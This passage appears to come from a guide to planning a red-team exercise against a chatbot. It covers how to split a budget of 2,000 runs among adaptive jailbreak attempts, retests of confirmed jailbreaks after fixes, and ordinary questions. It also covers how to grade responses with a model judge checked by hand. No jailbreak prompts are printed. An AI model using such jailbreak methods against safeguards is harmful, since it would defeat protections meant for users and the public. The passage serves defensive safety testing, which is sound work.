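A person or an agent then follows up adaptively on the 20 most dangerous requests that no jailbreak has worked on yet. If each try had a 5% chance of success, 20 tries would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

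The team saves the last 400 runs until the developers have made their fixes. It could use 150 to repeat 30 confirmed jailbreaks five times each, and another 150 to try five new variants of each one, in case the fix blocks only the original wording. The other 100 would be ordinary customers' questions, to check that the chatbot still answers them.

Reading all 2,000 responses at two minutes each would take about 67 hours. The team could instead have a model judge them, then check by hand every response it flags and about 100 that it doesn't. The team would report confirmed jailbreaks to the developers, starting with those whose answers would most help someone cause harm.

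The split should change with the results. If half the attacks in the second stage work, the team has plenty to fix and could move most of the adaptive runs to retests. If almost none work, the team has few successes to retest and could move those retest runs to the adaptive follow-up, which is more likely to find what fixed attacks missed. In either case, 2,000 runs leave most possible attacks untried, so the team's report should list the techniques it tried and the ones it left out.
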